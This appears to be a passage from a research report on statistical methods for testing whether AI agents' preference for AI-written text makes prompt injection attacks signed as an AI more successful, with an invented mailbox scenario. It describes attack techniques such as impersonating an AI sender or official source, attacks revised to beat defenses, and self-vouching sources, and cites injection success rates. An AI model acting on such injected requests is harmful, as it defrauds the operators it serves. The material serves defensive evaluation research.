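Attacks succeed 96 times with the AI label (24.0%) and 78 times with the human label (19.5%), so the authorship gap by stated author is 4.5 percentage points.

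McNemar's test compares the labels using only the 54 discordant pairs, in which the attack succeeded under one label and failed under the other. The other 346 attacks had the same result under both labels, so they don't show which label is more dangerous. If the label made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 18 would occur about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the labels' attack success rates runs from 0.9 to 8.1 percentage points.

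If the researchers had used 400 attacks for the AI label and a different 400 for the human label, the same rates would have given an interval from −1.2 to 10.2 points, which includes zero. Using the same attacks for both labels narrows the interval because a strong attack tends to succeed under both. If success under one label were unrelated to success under the other, only about 19 attacks would have succeeded under both, instead of the 60 that did. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences item by item for this reason.

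McNemar's test has little power when there are few discordant pairs, which are cases where the two methods being compared disagree. *SynChain* (2026) used it to compare an AI judge with people on 100 recorded attacks. They disagreed on four, all of which the judge had wrongly counted as successes, and the test gave p = 0.125. That is the lowest p-value possible with four disagreements, so the test could not have found a significant difference. *SynChain* nevertheless reports this as no evidence of a systematic difference.

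Chance also affects individual runs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a model's score can change more between two runs of the same test than the reported gap between two different models. An attack with a 50% chance of success under either label would produce a discordant pair half the time. This doesn't favor either label, but it makes a real effect harder to detect. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times and calculating its own success rate. An attack that succeeds in five of ten runs when labeled AI-written and three of ten when labeled human-written then contributes a single difference of 0.2, because all twenty runs test the same attack.

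The researchers can also run the whole set twice under the AI label and compare the two results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the two AI-label runs often differ by four or five points, a gap of 4.5 points between the AI and human labels means very little.

### Attacks by the same author

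The calculation above assumes that the 400 attacks are independent, but they may not be if 20 authors each wrote 20 of them. One author might often mention automatic invoice matching, which makes an AI signature more believable. All 20 of that author's emails could then do better with the AI label for the same reason.

If each author wrote $m$ attacks and the AI–human differences within an author's work have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average gap grows by a factor of

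$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 20$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the confidence interval becomes about 1.7 times as wide. It runs from −1.6 to 10.6 points, so the result is no longer significant.

A common solution is to resample whole authors. The researchers draw 20 authors at random from their 20, allowing repeats, and recompute the gap from all the attacks those authors wrote. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. *evalci* cites work in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times as large as the usual ones. Attacks with the same goal can also be related, so the researchers should check how much the result depends on a few goals.

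Comparing actual authors is harder than comparing labels, because the same message can be shown under both labels but has only one actual author. If ten people and ten AI systems write the emails, the sample is closer to ten observations per group than to hundreds, however many emails each one writes.

### Worse judgment or greater readiness to act?

In the invented example, the AI label might make the agent worse at telling attacks from real requests, or it might make the agent more willing to do anything the sender asks. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right from attacks alone, so they also send 400 legitimate requests, such as a real supplier's change of address, under both labels. Suppose the agent accepts 90% of them with the AI label and 84% with the human label.

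Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. It treats the agent as if it gave each request a score for how legitimate it seems and acted on every request above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the average scores of legitimate requests and attacks, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use these formulas to study when models decide to act:

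$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of legitimate requests the agent accepts, and $F$ is the share of attacks it accepts, which is the compromise rate. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative criterion means the agent leans toward acting.

| Label | Legitimate requests accepted | Attacks accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
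|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 24.0% | 1.99 | −0.29 |
| Human | 84% | 19.5% | 1.85 | −0.07 |

The AI label makes the agent readier to accept everything, with no sign that it makes the agent worse at telling attacks from requests. Sensitivity is slightly higher with the AI label, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.15. The criterion moves by 0.22, nearly three times its standard error. (Both standard errors ignore the pairing and the shared authors.)

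If the agent had accepted 84% of legitimate requests under both labels, the AI label would have raised acceptance only of the thieves' requests, and sensitivity would have fallen from 1.85 with the human label to 1.70 with the AI label. Reliably detecting a drop that small would take roughly seven times as many requests, unless the pairing greatly reduced the number needed.

A generally compliant model, by contrast, might accept 97% of legitimate requests and 60% of attacks, whoever signs them. Its criterion would be about −1.07 under both labels, so it would show no authorship gap. Researchers can therefore use a model's average criterion to measure its general compliance, and the change in criterion between labels to measure how much more readily it acts for AI senders.

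Signal detection theory seems to describe language models fairly well. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 14 usable comparisons in which researchers tried to change a model's readiness to give a particular answer. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, but sensitivity shifted reliably in only three. Dong and colleagues show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. On a test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely used the tool when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

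Dong and colleagues also warn that a criterion calculated in this way depends on the mix of examples in the test. Every model should therefore get the same set of requests. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, should also stay the same, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature affects both sensitivity and criterion.

A shift in the criterion makes the agent more helpful to honest senders, but a thief can also choose to sign as an AI, which in this example makes attacks succeed about 23% more often. Wrongly refusing a supplier's request usually just means a delay, while wrongly accepting a change of bank details can lose the whole payment. Whether the criterion has shifted or the agent can't tell honest requests from fraudulent ones matters mainly for the remedy. A company could correct a shift by setting a stricter threshold for AI senders,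 though the agent would then refuse more of their honest requests. If the agent couldn't tell the requests apart, a stricter threshold would do much less good, and the agent would need better information, such as a supplier's confirmation by phone.

### Repeated attempts

A small gap between two attack success rates can grow when attackers try repeatedly, then shrink as both rates approach 100%. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works 2% of the time has a $1-0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and one that works 3% of the time has a 78% chance, so a gap of one percentage point grows to about 14. After 200 attempts, the chances are 98.2% and 99.8%, and the gap is less than 2 points.

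Repeated attack attempts are usually far from independent. In *PISmith*, attacks against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo succeeded 24% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, about 94% of cases would have had at least one success in ten attempts, but only 38% did. Some cases must be much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts mostly succeed again on the easy ones. The US AI Safety Institute saw a larger rise, from 57% to 80%, when it repeated its attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

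Researchers should measure success after 10 or 50 attempts directly, because that rate better reflects the danger from a persistent thief. They should report it beside the single-attempt rate, which is better for testing whether the label has an effect.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

An experiment may miss even a strong effect of authorship when nearly every attack succeeds or nearly every attack fails. In *LongPIBench*, a plain injected instruction and a message impersonating an authority both succeeded 100% of the time when Llama 3.1 8B reviewed papers, but when the same model summarized emails, the plain instruction succeeded 21% of the time and the impersonation 70%.

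The same thing happens near zero. In the invented example, the AI label raises the compromise rate from 19.5% to 24%, a shift of about 0.15 on the $z$ scale. If a better-protected agent had a compromise rate of 1% with the human label, the same shift would raise that rate only to 1.5%. Detecting that difference without pairing would take about 8,000 attacks per label.

Signal detection formulas don't solve this problem, since $z$ is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds half a success and one trial to the counts. But the corrected $z$ depends on the number of trials. An agent that resists all 100 attacks gets a $z$ of −2.58, and one that resists all 400 gets −3.02, so the second appears more sensitive only because the researchers tested it more.

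It is better to avoid attack goals that almost always or almost never succeed. The researchers can find suitable goals in a pilot study, using messages that they won't use in the tournament. They should choose goals by their overall success rate, without looking at the difference between labels, or they may select goals that showed a gap by chance.

### The rate depends on the defense and the attack

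A compromise rate doesn't belong to a model alone. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, test a defense that passes an agent only the parts of emails and web pages that it needs for its task. They report these results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks with 560 attacks:

| Defense and attack | Compromise rate | Ordinary tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attacks | 50.2% | 37.0% |
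| ATrust, standard attacks | 3.6% | 46.2% |
| ATrust, attacks that another model revised to beat it | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| ATrust, attacks that vouch for their own sources | 12.1% | 38.4% |
| CaMeL, standard attacks | 0% | 0% |

Adding one sentence that called the sources trusted and useful more than tripled the compromise rate under ATrust. NIST describes a similar problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks well, but new attacks written specifically for it succeeded far more often. On AgentDyn, the rival defense CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks.

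A test of authorship must therefore use the same defense against AI-written and human-written attacks. The defense may also interfere with the test. ATrust, for example, is designed to leave out greetings and polite phrasing when it condenses a message, so it might remove some of the style, or even the signature, before the agent sees them. Researchers should run the test both with no defense and with a realistic one.

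The choice of setup can change which model looks more vulnerable. With no defense, GPT-4o-mini was compromised much more often than Qwen3-Coder on AgentDyn (50.2% vs. 14.6%) but less often on AgentDojo (44.3% vs. 51.2%). With the ATrust defense on AgentDyn, the two were nearly equal, at 3.6% and 4.5%. A favoritism score that correctly predicted which of these models was compromised more often in one of these tests would be wrong in another.

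## Can a correlation show that favoritism predicts compromise?

The easiest way to test the hypothesis is to measure favoritism and the compromise rate in a few dozen models, then check whether the two rise together. But such a correlation can be used to answer two different questions, which are easy to confuse, and few independent models are available.

### Between models and within one model

A *between-model* correlation shows whether attackers succeed more often against models with more favoritism. A *within-model* correlation shows whether one model gives in more often in the domains, languages or system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model) where its own favoritism is stronger. The manufacturer choosing a model for its accounts mailbox needs the between-model correlation, while a developer deciding whether to reduce a model's favoritism learns more from the within-model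 one.

The two correlations can have opposite signs, for example if stronger models both favor AI text more and resist attacks better. In this invented example, each cell gives a model's favoritism in percentage points, followed by its compromise rate.

| Model | Supplier emails | Calendar invitations | Shared documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 points, 45% | 5 points, 35% | 10 points, 40% | 10 points, 40% |
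| Middling | 20 points, 20% | 25 points, 23% | 15 points, 17% | 20 points, 20% |
| Strong | 25 points, 7% | 30 points, 9% | 35 points, 10% | 30 points, 9% |

The compromise rate rises with favoritism within each row but falls steeply between rows. Across all nine cells, the correlation is −0.78, which might lead someone to conclude that favoritism protects agents. The manufacturer should buy the strong model, but the model's developer shouldn't take that correlation as a reason not to reduce its favoritism.

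Real data can show a similar difference between and within models. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the files and tool outputs that agents read during long computer tasks. Attacks succeeded more often against models that took more steps on the same tasks without an attack (r about 0.50). Within a model, the number of steps had no relationship with success (r about 0.00 over 21,532 runs). The within-model result therefore doesn't support shortening an agent's tasks to make it safer, though the between-model correlation might suggest doing so. The between-model correlation is also uncertain, because it seems to rest on 15 models, which would give it a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.81.

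### An equation with two slopes

A multilevel logistic regression can estimate both relationships at once. Let $Y_{ijd}$ be 1 if attack $i$ succeeds against model $j$ in domain $d$, and 0 if it fails. Let $F_{jd}$ be the model's favoritism in that domain and $\bar F_j$ its average over all domains. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{ijd}=1)}{P(Y_{ijd}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(F_{jd}-\bar F_j) + \beta_B\,\bar F_j + \delta_d + a_i + u_j + w_{jd}$$

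| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | The starting level, in log-odds |
| $\beta_W$ | The within-model slope: how the odds of compromise change where a model's favoritism is above its own average |
| $\beta_B$ | The between-model slope: how the odds differ between models with different average favoritism |
| $\delta_d$ | How easy attacks are in domain $d$, whichever model is the target |
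| $a_i$ | How strong attack $i$ is |
| $u_j$ | How vulnerable model $j$ is for reasons unrelated to its favoritism |
| $w_{jd}$ | Any remaining peculiarity of model $j$ in domain $d$ |

The regression treats $a_i$, $u_j$ and $w_{jd}$ as random draws, so it estimates how much each one varies and includes that variation in the uncertainty of the slopes. In the invented example, $\beta_W$ is +0.04 per point and $\beta_B$ is −0.098. Five more points of favoritism therefore multiply the odds of compromise by 1.22 within a model and by 0.61 between models. A regression with only one slope for $F_{jd}$ would mix these two effects and estimate neither correctly.

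The domain term matters because favoritism may vary across domains in much the same way for every model. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models favored AI descriptions far more for products than for papers or films. If every model's favoritism peaks in the same domain, $\delta_d$ absorbs the pattern and leaves almost no variation for estimating $\beta_W$. The invented example avoids this problem because each model's favoritism peaks in a different domain.

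Changing the topic may not alter a model's vulnerability much either. In tests of models that rank search results, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.969 between the success rates of attacks on each model with general and specialized datasets. Changing the system prompt will probably produce more variation within a model.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) shows how large such changes can be. In the experiment, an employee asks an AI procurement assistant which of five vendors should supply toner. Three vendors charge about $3,000 and deliver in two or three days. The other two charge more than $5,000 and take at least a week, but only they have an environmental certificate. The system prompt mentions a regulation covering purchases over $1,000, and the researchers varied its wording and what it said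 about fines. When the prompt mentioned a small, unlikely fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified vendor every time if the prompt also said the regulation required one, but 8% of the time if it merely said that such a regulation existed.

A within-model comparison controls for everything about a model that stays constant, including its size and most of its training, but not for things that change with the prompt or the language. For example, a model might be less careful in Hungarian than in English, so that in Hungarian it more often overrates polished AI prose and approves doubtful requests. Its within-model correlation would then be positive even if the favoritism caused none of the compromises.

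### How many models a correlation needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the required number of models is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3,$$

where $r$ is the true correlation. The function artanh rescales correlations so that the chance error is about the same size at every value.

Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. With 12 models, the number Okamoto and colleagues tested, a study is likely to detect only correlations above roughly 0.73. At that level, favoritism would account for more than half of the variation in compromise rates, which seems unlikely because training, general compliance and the defense also matter.

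Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study has only about a 15% chance of a significant result, and any significant positive correlation would be nearly twice the true value or larger.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3), with a 95% interval from about −0.74 to 0.29. More capable models could therefore be much less vulnerable or slightly more vulnerable, and another 250,000 attempts on the same 13 models would hardly narrow that range.

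### Noisy scores make the correlation look weaker

Neither score is exact. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation across models that reflects real differences between them. Random error in either score shrinks the correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_F \times \text{reliability}_C}$$

If the measures of favoritism and compromise have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.37, and detecting it takes about 54 models instead of the 29 needed with perfectly reliable measures. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, but this widens the confidence interval in the same proportion, so they still need to test more models.

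Running more attacks per model reduces this problem. Suppose models' true compromise rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of eight points. With 50 independent attacks per model, the standard error of each measured rate is about 5.7 points and the reliability is 0.67. With 400 attacks, the error falls to two points and the reliability rises to 0.94, so adding more attacks would improve it little.

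That calculation covers only chance variation between trials. If the researchers want to measure vulnerability in general, the choice of benchmark adds an error that more trials can't reduce. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on two sets of office tasks in which some information was missing, irrelevant or wrong, and measured how much performance dropped. The models' rankings on the two sets were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 by the published figures. The correlation may well be higher for attacks, since these tasks involved only accidental flaws in the input. Still, a study with one benchmark should present its result as a finding about that benchmark.

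A single faulty score can also distort a correlation in a small sample. Nguyen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of 19 models, at 3.2%. They warn that this rate doesn't reflect robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. A researcher who correlated these scores with favoritism would mistake the effect of the spending limit for robustness.

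### Why thousands of attacks don't help

If a study attacks each of 12 models 1,000 times, treating the 12,000 results as independent can make a chance correlation look almost certainly real. Suppose again that the models' true compromise rates have a standard deviation of eight percentage points around a mean of 20%, and that favoritism is unrelated to them. With only 12 models, a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time. An analysis that treated every attack as independent would give a correlation of 0.3 a z-score of 6.6.

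In Żatuchin's own-model test, for example, z was 3.9 when each trial counted as independent, but p was 0.14 when the models were the units. The result weakened because choices varied more between pairings of writer and chooser than chance in the trials predicts. They varied 3.7 times as much for products and 7.4 times as much for films. For papers the figure was only 1.1, so more trials would have helped there.

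Żatuchin also calculated what a larger study of own-model preference would need in order to detect a true premium of five points:

| Models, each both writing and choosing | Trials per pairing | Total trials | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

Testing eight models works as well as testing five models with almost six times as many trials. The percentages could be off by about ten points, because they depend on an estimate of how much the pairings vary. The exact figures don't apply to a correlation between favoritism and compromise, but there too, once each model's scores are reasonably reliable, the money is better spent on another model than on more trials.

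Without $u_j$ and $w_{jd}$ in the multilevel equation, the regression would count 1,000 attacks on one vulnerable model as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about favoritism.

There is more data for estimating the within-model slope. Twelve models in ten domains give 120 cells, and about 99 independent comparisons remain after the regression accounts for the average of each model and each domain. This advantage shrinks if the slope differs from model to model, because 12 models then give only 12 examples of it.

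### Models from the same family

Even 30 models may not be 30 independent observations, because developers reuse data and training methods and often train small models on the outputs of large ones. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% of the time against three Claude models and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more for its robustness than its capability does.

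Suppose a study has 24 models, four from each of six developers, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on both favoritism and compromise. The effective number of models is then about

$$\frac{24}{1+(4-1)\times 0.7\times 0.7} \approx 10.$$

With 24 independent models, the study would probably detect a correlation of 0.55. If the models are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the correlation would have to be 0.79 for the study to be as likely to detect it.

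Models from the same developer aren't always so similar. Nguyen and colleagues report attack success rates of 8.4% for GPT-5 Nano and 33.8% for GPT-4o mini. In *AgentPerturb*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its performance on one set of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, though the two differ by a single point on a general capability index. The researchers should therefore use their own data to estimate how much a developer's models resemble each other, by adding a term for the developer next to $u_j$, and choose models from as many developers as they can. Five versions of one company's model are useful for comparing siblings, but they add little evidence that favoritism matters across the industry.

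### Does favoritism add anything?

If a study finds a solid correlation across models between favoritism toward AI and compromise, general compliance, capability or deference to authority could explain it. For a company that already knows how a model scores on those three, a favoritism test is useful only if it improves the prediction of compromise.

Capability is probably the least worrying of the three. Besides the −0.31 from the competition, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models coped slightly better with faulty information, but not significantly so. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested whether persuasive wording could sway 14 models grading answers, and found that larger models weren't reliably harder to sway. The scores GPT-4o gave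 shifted more than those given by the smaller GPT-4o mini.

If capability correlates at −0.3 with compromise and at 0.5 with favoritism, it creates a correlation of only −0.15 between favoritism and compromise. The invented example of the weak and strong models therefore probably exaggerates the effect of capability. A correlation of −0.15 would still be enough to hide a modest positive effect of favoritism on compromise.

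Deference to authority is a more serious rival explanation, and it involves more than one trait. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a wrong answer attached. In one version, a "verified source" endorsed the answer. In another, the user endorsed it and claimed to be an expert. The table shows by how many percentage points each endorsement changed the rate of wrong answers in five of the models.

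| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would appear about equally hard to mislead on a test of agreement with users, but a verified source misleads Grok almost every time and Gemini almost never. Within some models, agreement with sources can also change without a similar change in agreement with users. When Kumar and Chopra removed from GPT-OSS the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement, its agreement with wrong sources fell by 77.5 points, while its agreement with wrong users rose by 8.4.

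This matters for the mailbox agent because it may read "AI billing assistant" as an official system and "Maria in billing" as just another person making a request. An apparent preference for AI could then be deference to sources that seem official. A study should score each model on deference to AI and on deference to such sources, and include both scores in the regression. It should also collect its own data on agents' actions, since Kumar and Chopra measured only answers to questions.

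General compliance is the hardest to control for. The procurement experiment comes closest to measuring it in a realistic job, but Okamoto and colleagues use "compliance" to mean following the regulation, so their highly compliant agents are the ones that resist pressure. Across the 12 combinations of wording and fine, the models chose certified vendors between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Neither standard benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted how often a model did so. With only 12 models, this result rules out a very strong relationship but could easily miss a moderate one. It is still a good reason to measure how readily an agent gives way instead of inferring it from benchmark scores.

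A good measure of general compliance also has to average over many kinds of pressure, because the ranking of models can change with the prompt. When the prompt said certified vendors were required and mentioned the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast tied for the best score at 100%, and Gemini 3 Flash was last at 34%. With the neutral wording, Grok fell to 8%, slightly below Gemini's 10%. When the employee added that the delivery was urgent, all 12 models fell to 9% or less, which left almost no differences for any score to predict.

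### Controls that don't fully control

Adding a general-compliance score to the regression creates two problems. One is sample size. Suppose favoritism correlates with compromise at 0.5 and with general compliance at 0.6, and general compliance correlates with compromise at 0.7. The correlation between favoritism and compromise among equally compliant models is then

$$\frac{0.5-0.6\times0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.7^2)}} \approx 0.14.$$

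Detecting that would take about 400 models. Nobody has 400 independent models.

The other problem is that controlling for a noisy measure of compliance removes only part of the confounding. Suppose general compliance explains the entire relationship, so that favoritism and compromise correlate at $0.6\times0.7=0.42$ overall but at zero among equally compliant models. If the compliance score has a reliability of 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.18 instead of zero. A favoritism score that adds nothing beyond compliance would then appear to add more than the useful score did in the previous example.

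A better approach is to correlate favoritism with each model's authorship gap rather than its overall compromise rate. General compliance should raise the success rate of all attacks, while favoritism toward AI should mainly raise that of attacks written by or attributed to AI. The researchers can correlate style preference with the gap by actual author, and label preference with the gap by stated author. They should express the gap in log-odds or as the change in the criterion from the signal detection analysis. A gap in percentage points tends to be larger for models with middling compromise rates, so it would still partly depend on general compliance.

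Unfortunately, a gap is much noisier than the two rates that produce it. If the AI and human rates each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7 across models, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{0.8-0.7}{1-0.7} \approx 0.33.$$

A true correlation of 0.5 with favoritism would then appear as about 0.24, and detecting it would require about 130 models. Running more attacks per model is worthwhile in this case. If that can raise the reliability of each rate to 0.95, and the correlation between the rates rises to 0.83 as the noise falls, the gap's reliability roughly doubles to 0.71 and the number of models needed drops to about 61. Sending the same attacks under both labels also helps.

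### Predicting models left out of the analysis

A regression can fit 20 AI models very well and still predict the next one badly, especially if it has several predictors. So the researchers should test whether favoritism improves predictions for models that weren't used to fit the regression. They compare one regression that uses general compliance, capability and both kinds of deference with another that adds favoritism. For each, they leave out one developer's models at a time, fit the regression to the rest, and measure the error in predicting the omitted models' compromise rates. If adding favoritism reduces the average error from six percentage points to five, the company can decide whether that improvement justifies the extra test.

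Leaving out one model at a time would make the test too easy, because the regression could learn that model's vulnerability from other models in its family. *DecisionRobust* (2026) selected its attacks using six models, then also ran them on 24 others, all of which made errors. Results for the two groups should be reported separately, because keeping the attacks that worked best on certain models overstates how vulnerable those models are. A score for one weakness also needs testing against another. In *DecisionRobust*, the model least affected by altered wording, with an error rate of 11.4%, gave the attacker's chosen answer for 55.3% of the injected instructions.

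The cleanest test uses models that don't exist yet. The researchers could publish their equation, wait for new models to be released, measure each one's favoritism, and post its predicted compromise rate before anyone attacks it. This is slow, but it prevents anyone from adjusting the analysis to fit the results.

Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data, is worth doing because there are many ways to find a correlation here. Favoritism can mean style preference, label preference or own-model preference (which was too small to detect in the product, paper and film data). With three domains and two kinds of authorship gap, that makes 18 possible correlations. If they were independent and all truly zero, there would be a 60% chance that at least one would be statistically significant.

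The plan should name one main correlation, treat the others as exploratory, and say which runs to exclude. A researcher who chooses the exclusions after seeing the correlation can unintentionally move it in either direction. In the procurement study, for example, the published rates omit trials in which the model named no identifiable vendor, which were 12.7% of Nemotron 3 Super's trials and 0.2% of Gemma 4's. Counting those trials as failures would lower Nemotron's score and leave Gemma's almost unchanged.

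### What a null result would exclude

If the researchers find a between-model correlation of exactly zero, the upper end of the 95% interval shows how strong a positive relationship could still be. The last column adjusts that upper end for reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8.

| Independent models | Highest correlation between the measured scores | Highest true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
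| 30 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

A null result from 12 models would rule out almost nothing of interest. A null result from 30 would rule out favoritism as a strong screening test, at least for the attacks and defenses in the study. It would take a null result from about 100 models to show that the favoritism score is nearly useless for choosing between models, and there may not be that many independent models.

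Favoritism could still cause compromises even if its correlation with compromise rates across models were precisely estimated at zero. It could raise every model's compromise rate by a similar amount, or stronger models' better resistance could cancel its effect. In the invented example, capability more than cancels favoritism's effect. A favoritism score that mixes style with labels could also show no correlation because the two have opposite effects. And if the tested models all had nearly the same favoritism, the study would provide little evidence about models with much more or less.

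A null within-model slope would be stronger evidence against a causal effect, provided that favoritism varied between the prompts and attacks succeeded neither almost always nor almost never. Suppose changing the system prompt moved favoritism by 30 points in each of a dozen unrelated models, while each model's authorship gap stayed within one point. Favoritism would then have little practical effect on those attacks, unless the prompts also changed something else that offset it.

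## What would tests across levels of safety training show?

Models from different developers differ in many ways besides favoritism, so a correlation across them can't isolate its effect. Researchers can remove many of these differences by comparing checkpoints of a single model, which are versions saved at successive stages of its training. They give each checkpoint the same favoritism tests and the same frozen attacks. If favoritism helps AI attackers, a training stage that changes favoritism should also change how much better AI-written attacks work than human-written ones.

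| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a base model to continue text from the web, books and code |
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | Trains the model on requests paired with good answers |
| Preference training (often DPO) | Shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely |
| Refusal training | Adds harmful requests for which the right answer is to decline |
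| Training against prompt injection | Hides instructions in documents and trains the model to ignore them |

Many developers also use reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. "Safety training" here means the defender agent's own training. The "safety-aligned" labels in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were instead applied to the agent's peers, and made those peers more persuasive.

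### Models with published stages

The best candidate is Olmo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the release includes every stage, checkpoint and dataset, and the Instruct version can use tools, so it could run the accounts mailbox. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several other chains that anyone can download:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Published stages |
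|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7, 32 | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 | 8 | SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 2 | 7, 13 | SFT, DPO |
| Zephyr | 7 | Base, SFT, DPO |

*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, with a base, an SFT and a preference-trained or otherwise aligned version of each. Ai2's newest suite, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026), is less useful here because it offers intermediate checkpoints only of small base models.

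None of the chains in the table has a separate refusal stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's training recipe, reports 150,000 safety examples among the 2.15 million conversations used for instruction tuning and 26,000 among the 270,000 preference pairs. The step from base to SFT therefore trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them at the same time.

To study training against prompt injection, researchers can compare a model that has had this training with the same model without it. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) takes an ordinary request and document, hides an unrelated instruction in the document, and trains the model to prefer the answer it would have given without that instruction. The untrained version writes the training answers, which limits unrelated changes in writing style and makes the pair unusually suitable for this experiment.

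However, Meta-SecAlign's protection is weak against attackers who adapt. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the training method, which keeps the model close to its undefended version even on documents that contain an attack. The SecPO method instead keeps the model close to how the undefended version would answer if the attack were absent. It also trains on much stronger attacks, found by searching up to 240 candidates. With 800 attempts per task, attackers succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 8.8% against the SecPO version.

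The Meta-SecAlign paper reported attack success rates below 10% against fixed attacks. Meta-SecAlign could therefore appear much safer than its twin in a tournament that replays finished messages, but there would be almost no difference between them in one with adaptive attackers. SecPO is a better choice for researchers who want a large contrast under both conditions, and its weights, code and training data are public. They could also apply SecPO's training to Olmo 3 to get nearly all the stages in one lineage.

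### What existing measurements suggest about favoritism

Searches up to early December 2026 found no measurement of favoritism toward AI text over human text in both the base and tuned versions of the same model. A search for prompt injection rates at each training stage also found none.

The closest result concerns models' preference for their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models chose their own answers over another model's, then subtracted how often three stronger models chose those same answers. At face value, tuning almost eliminated the preference in Llama 3.1 8B, which was 25.6 points for the base version and 0.2 points for the tuned version.

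But a poor judge can get a high score without favoring itself. A model that guesses picks its own answer half the time. If stronger judges pick that answer only 25% of the time because it is usually worse, guessing alone produces an apparent preference of 25 points. The drop from 25.6 to 0.2 may therefore mostly reflect better judgment. In a test of AI against human text, a base model that guessed would look neutral.

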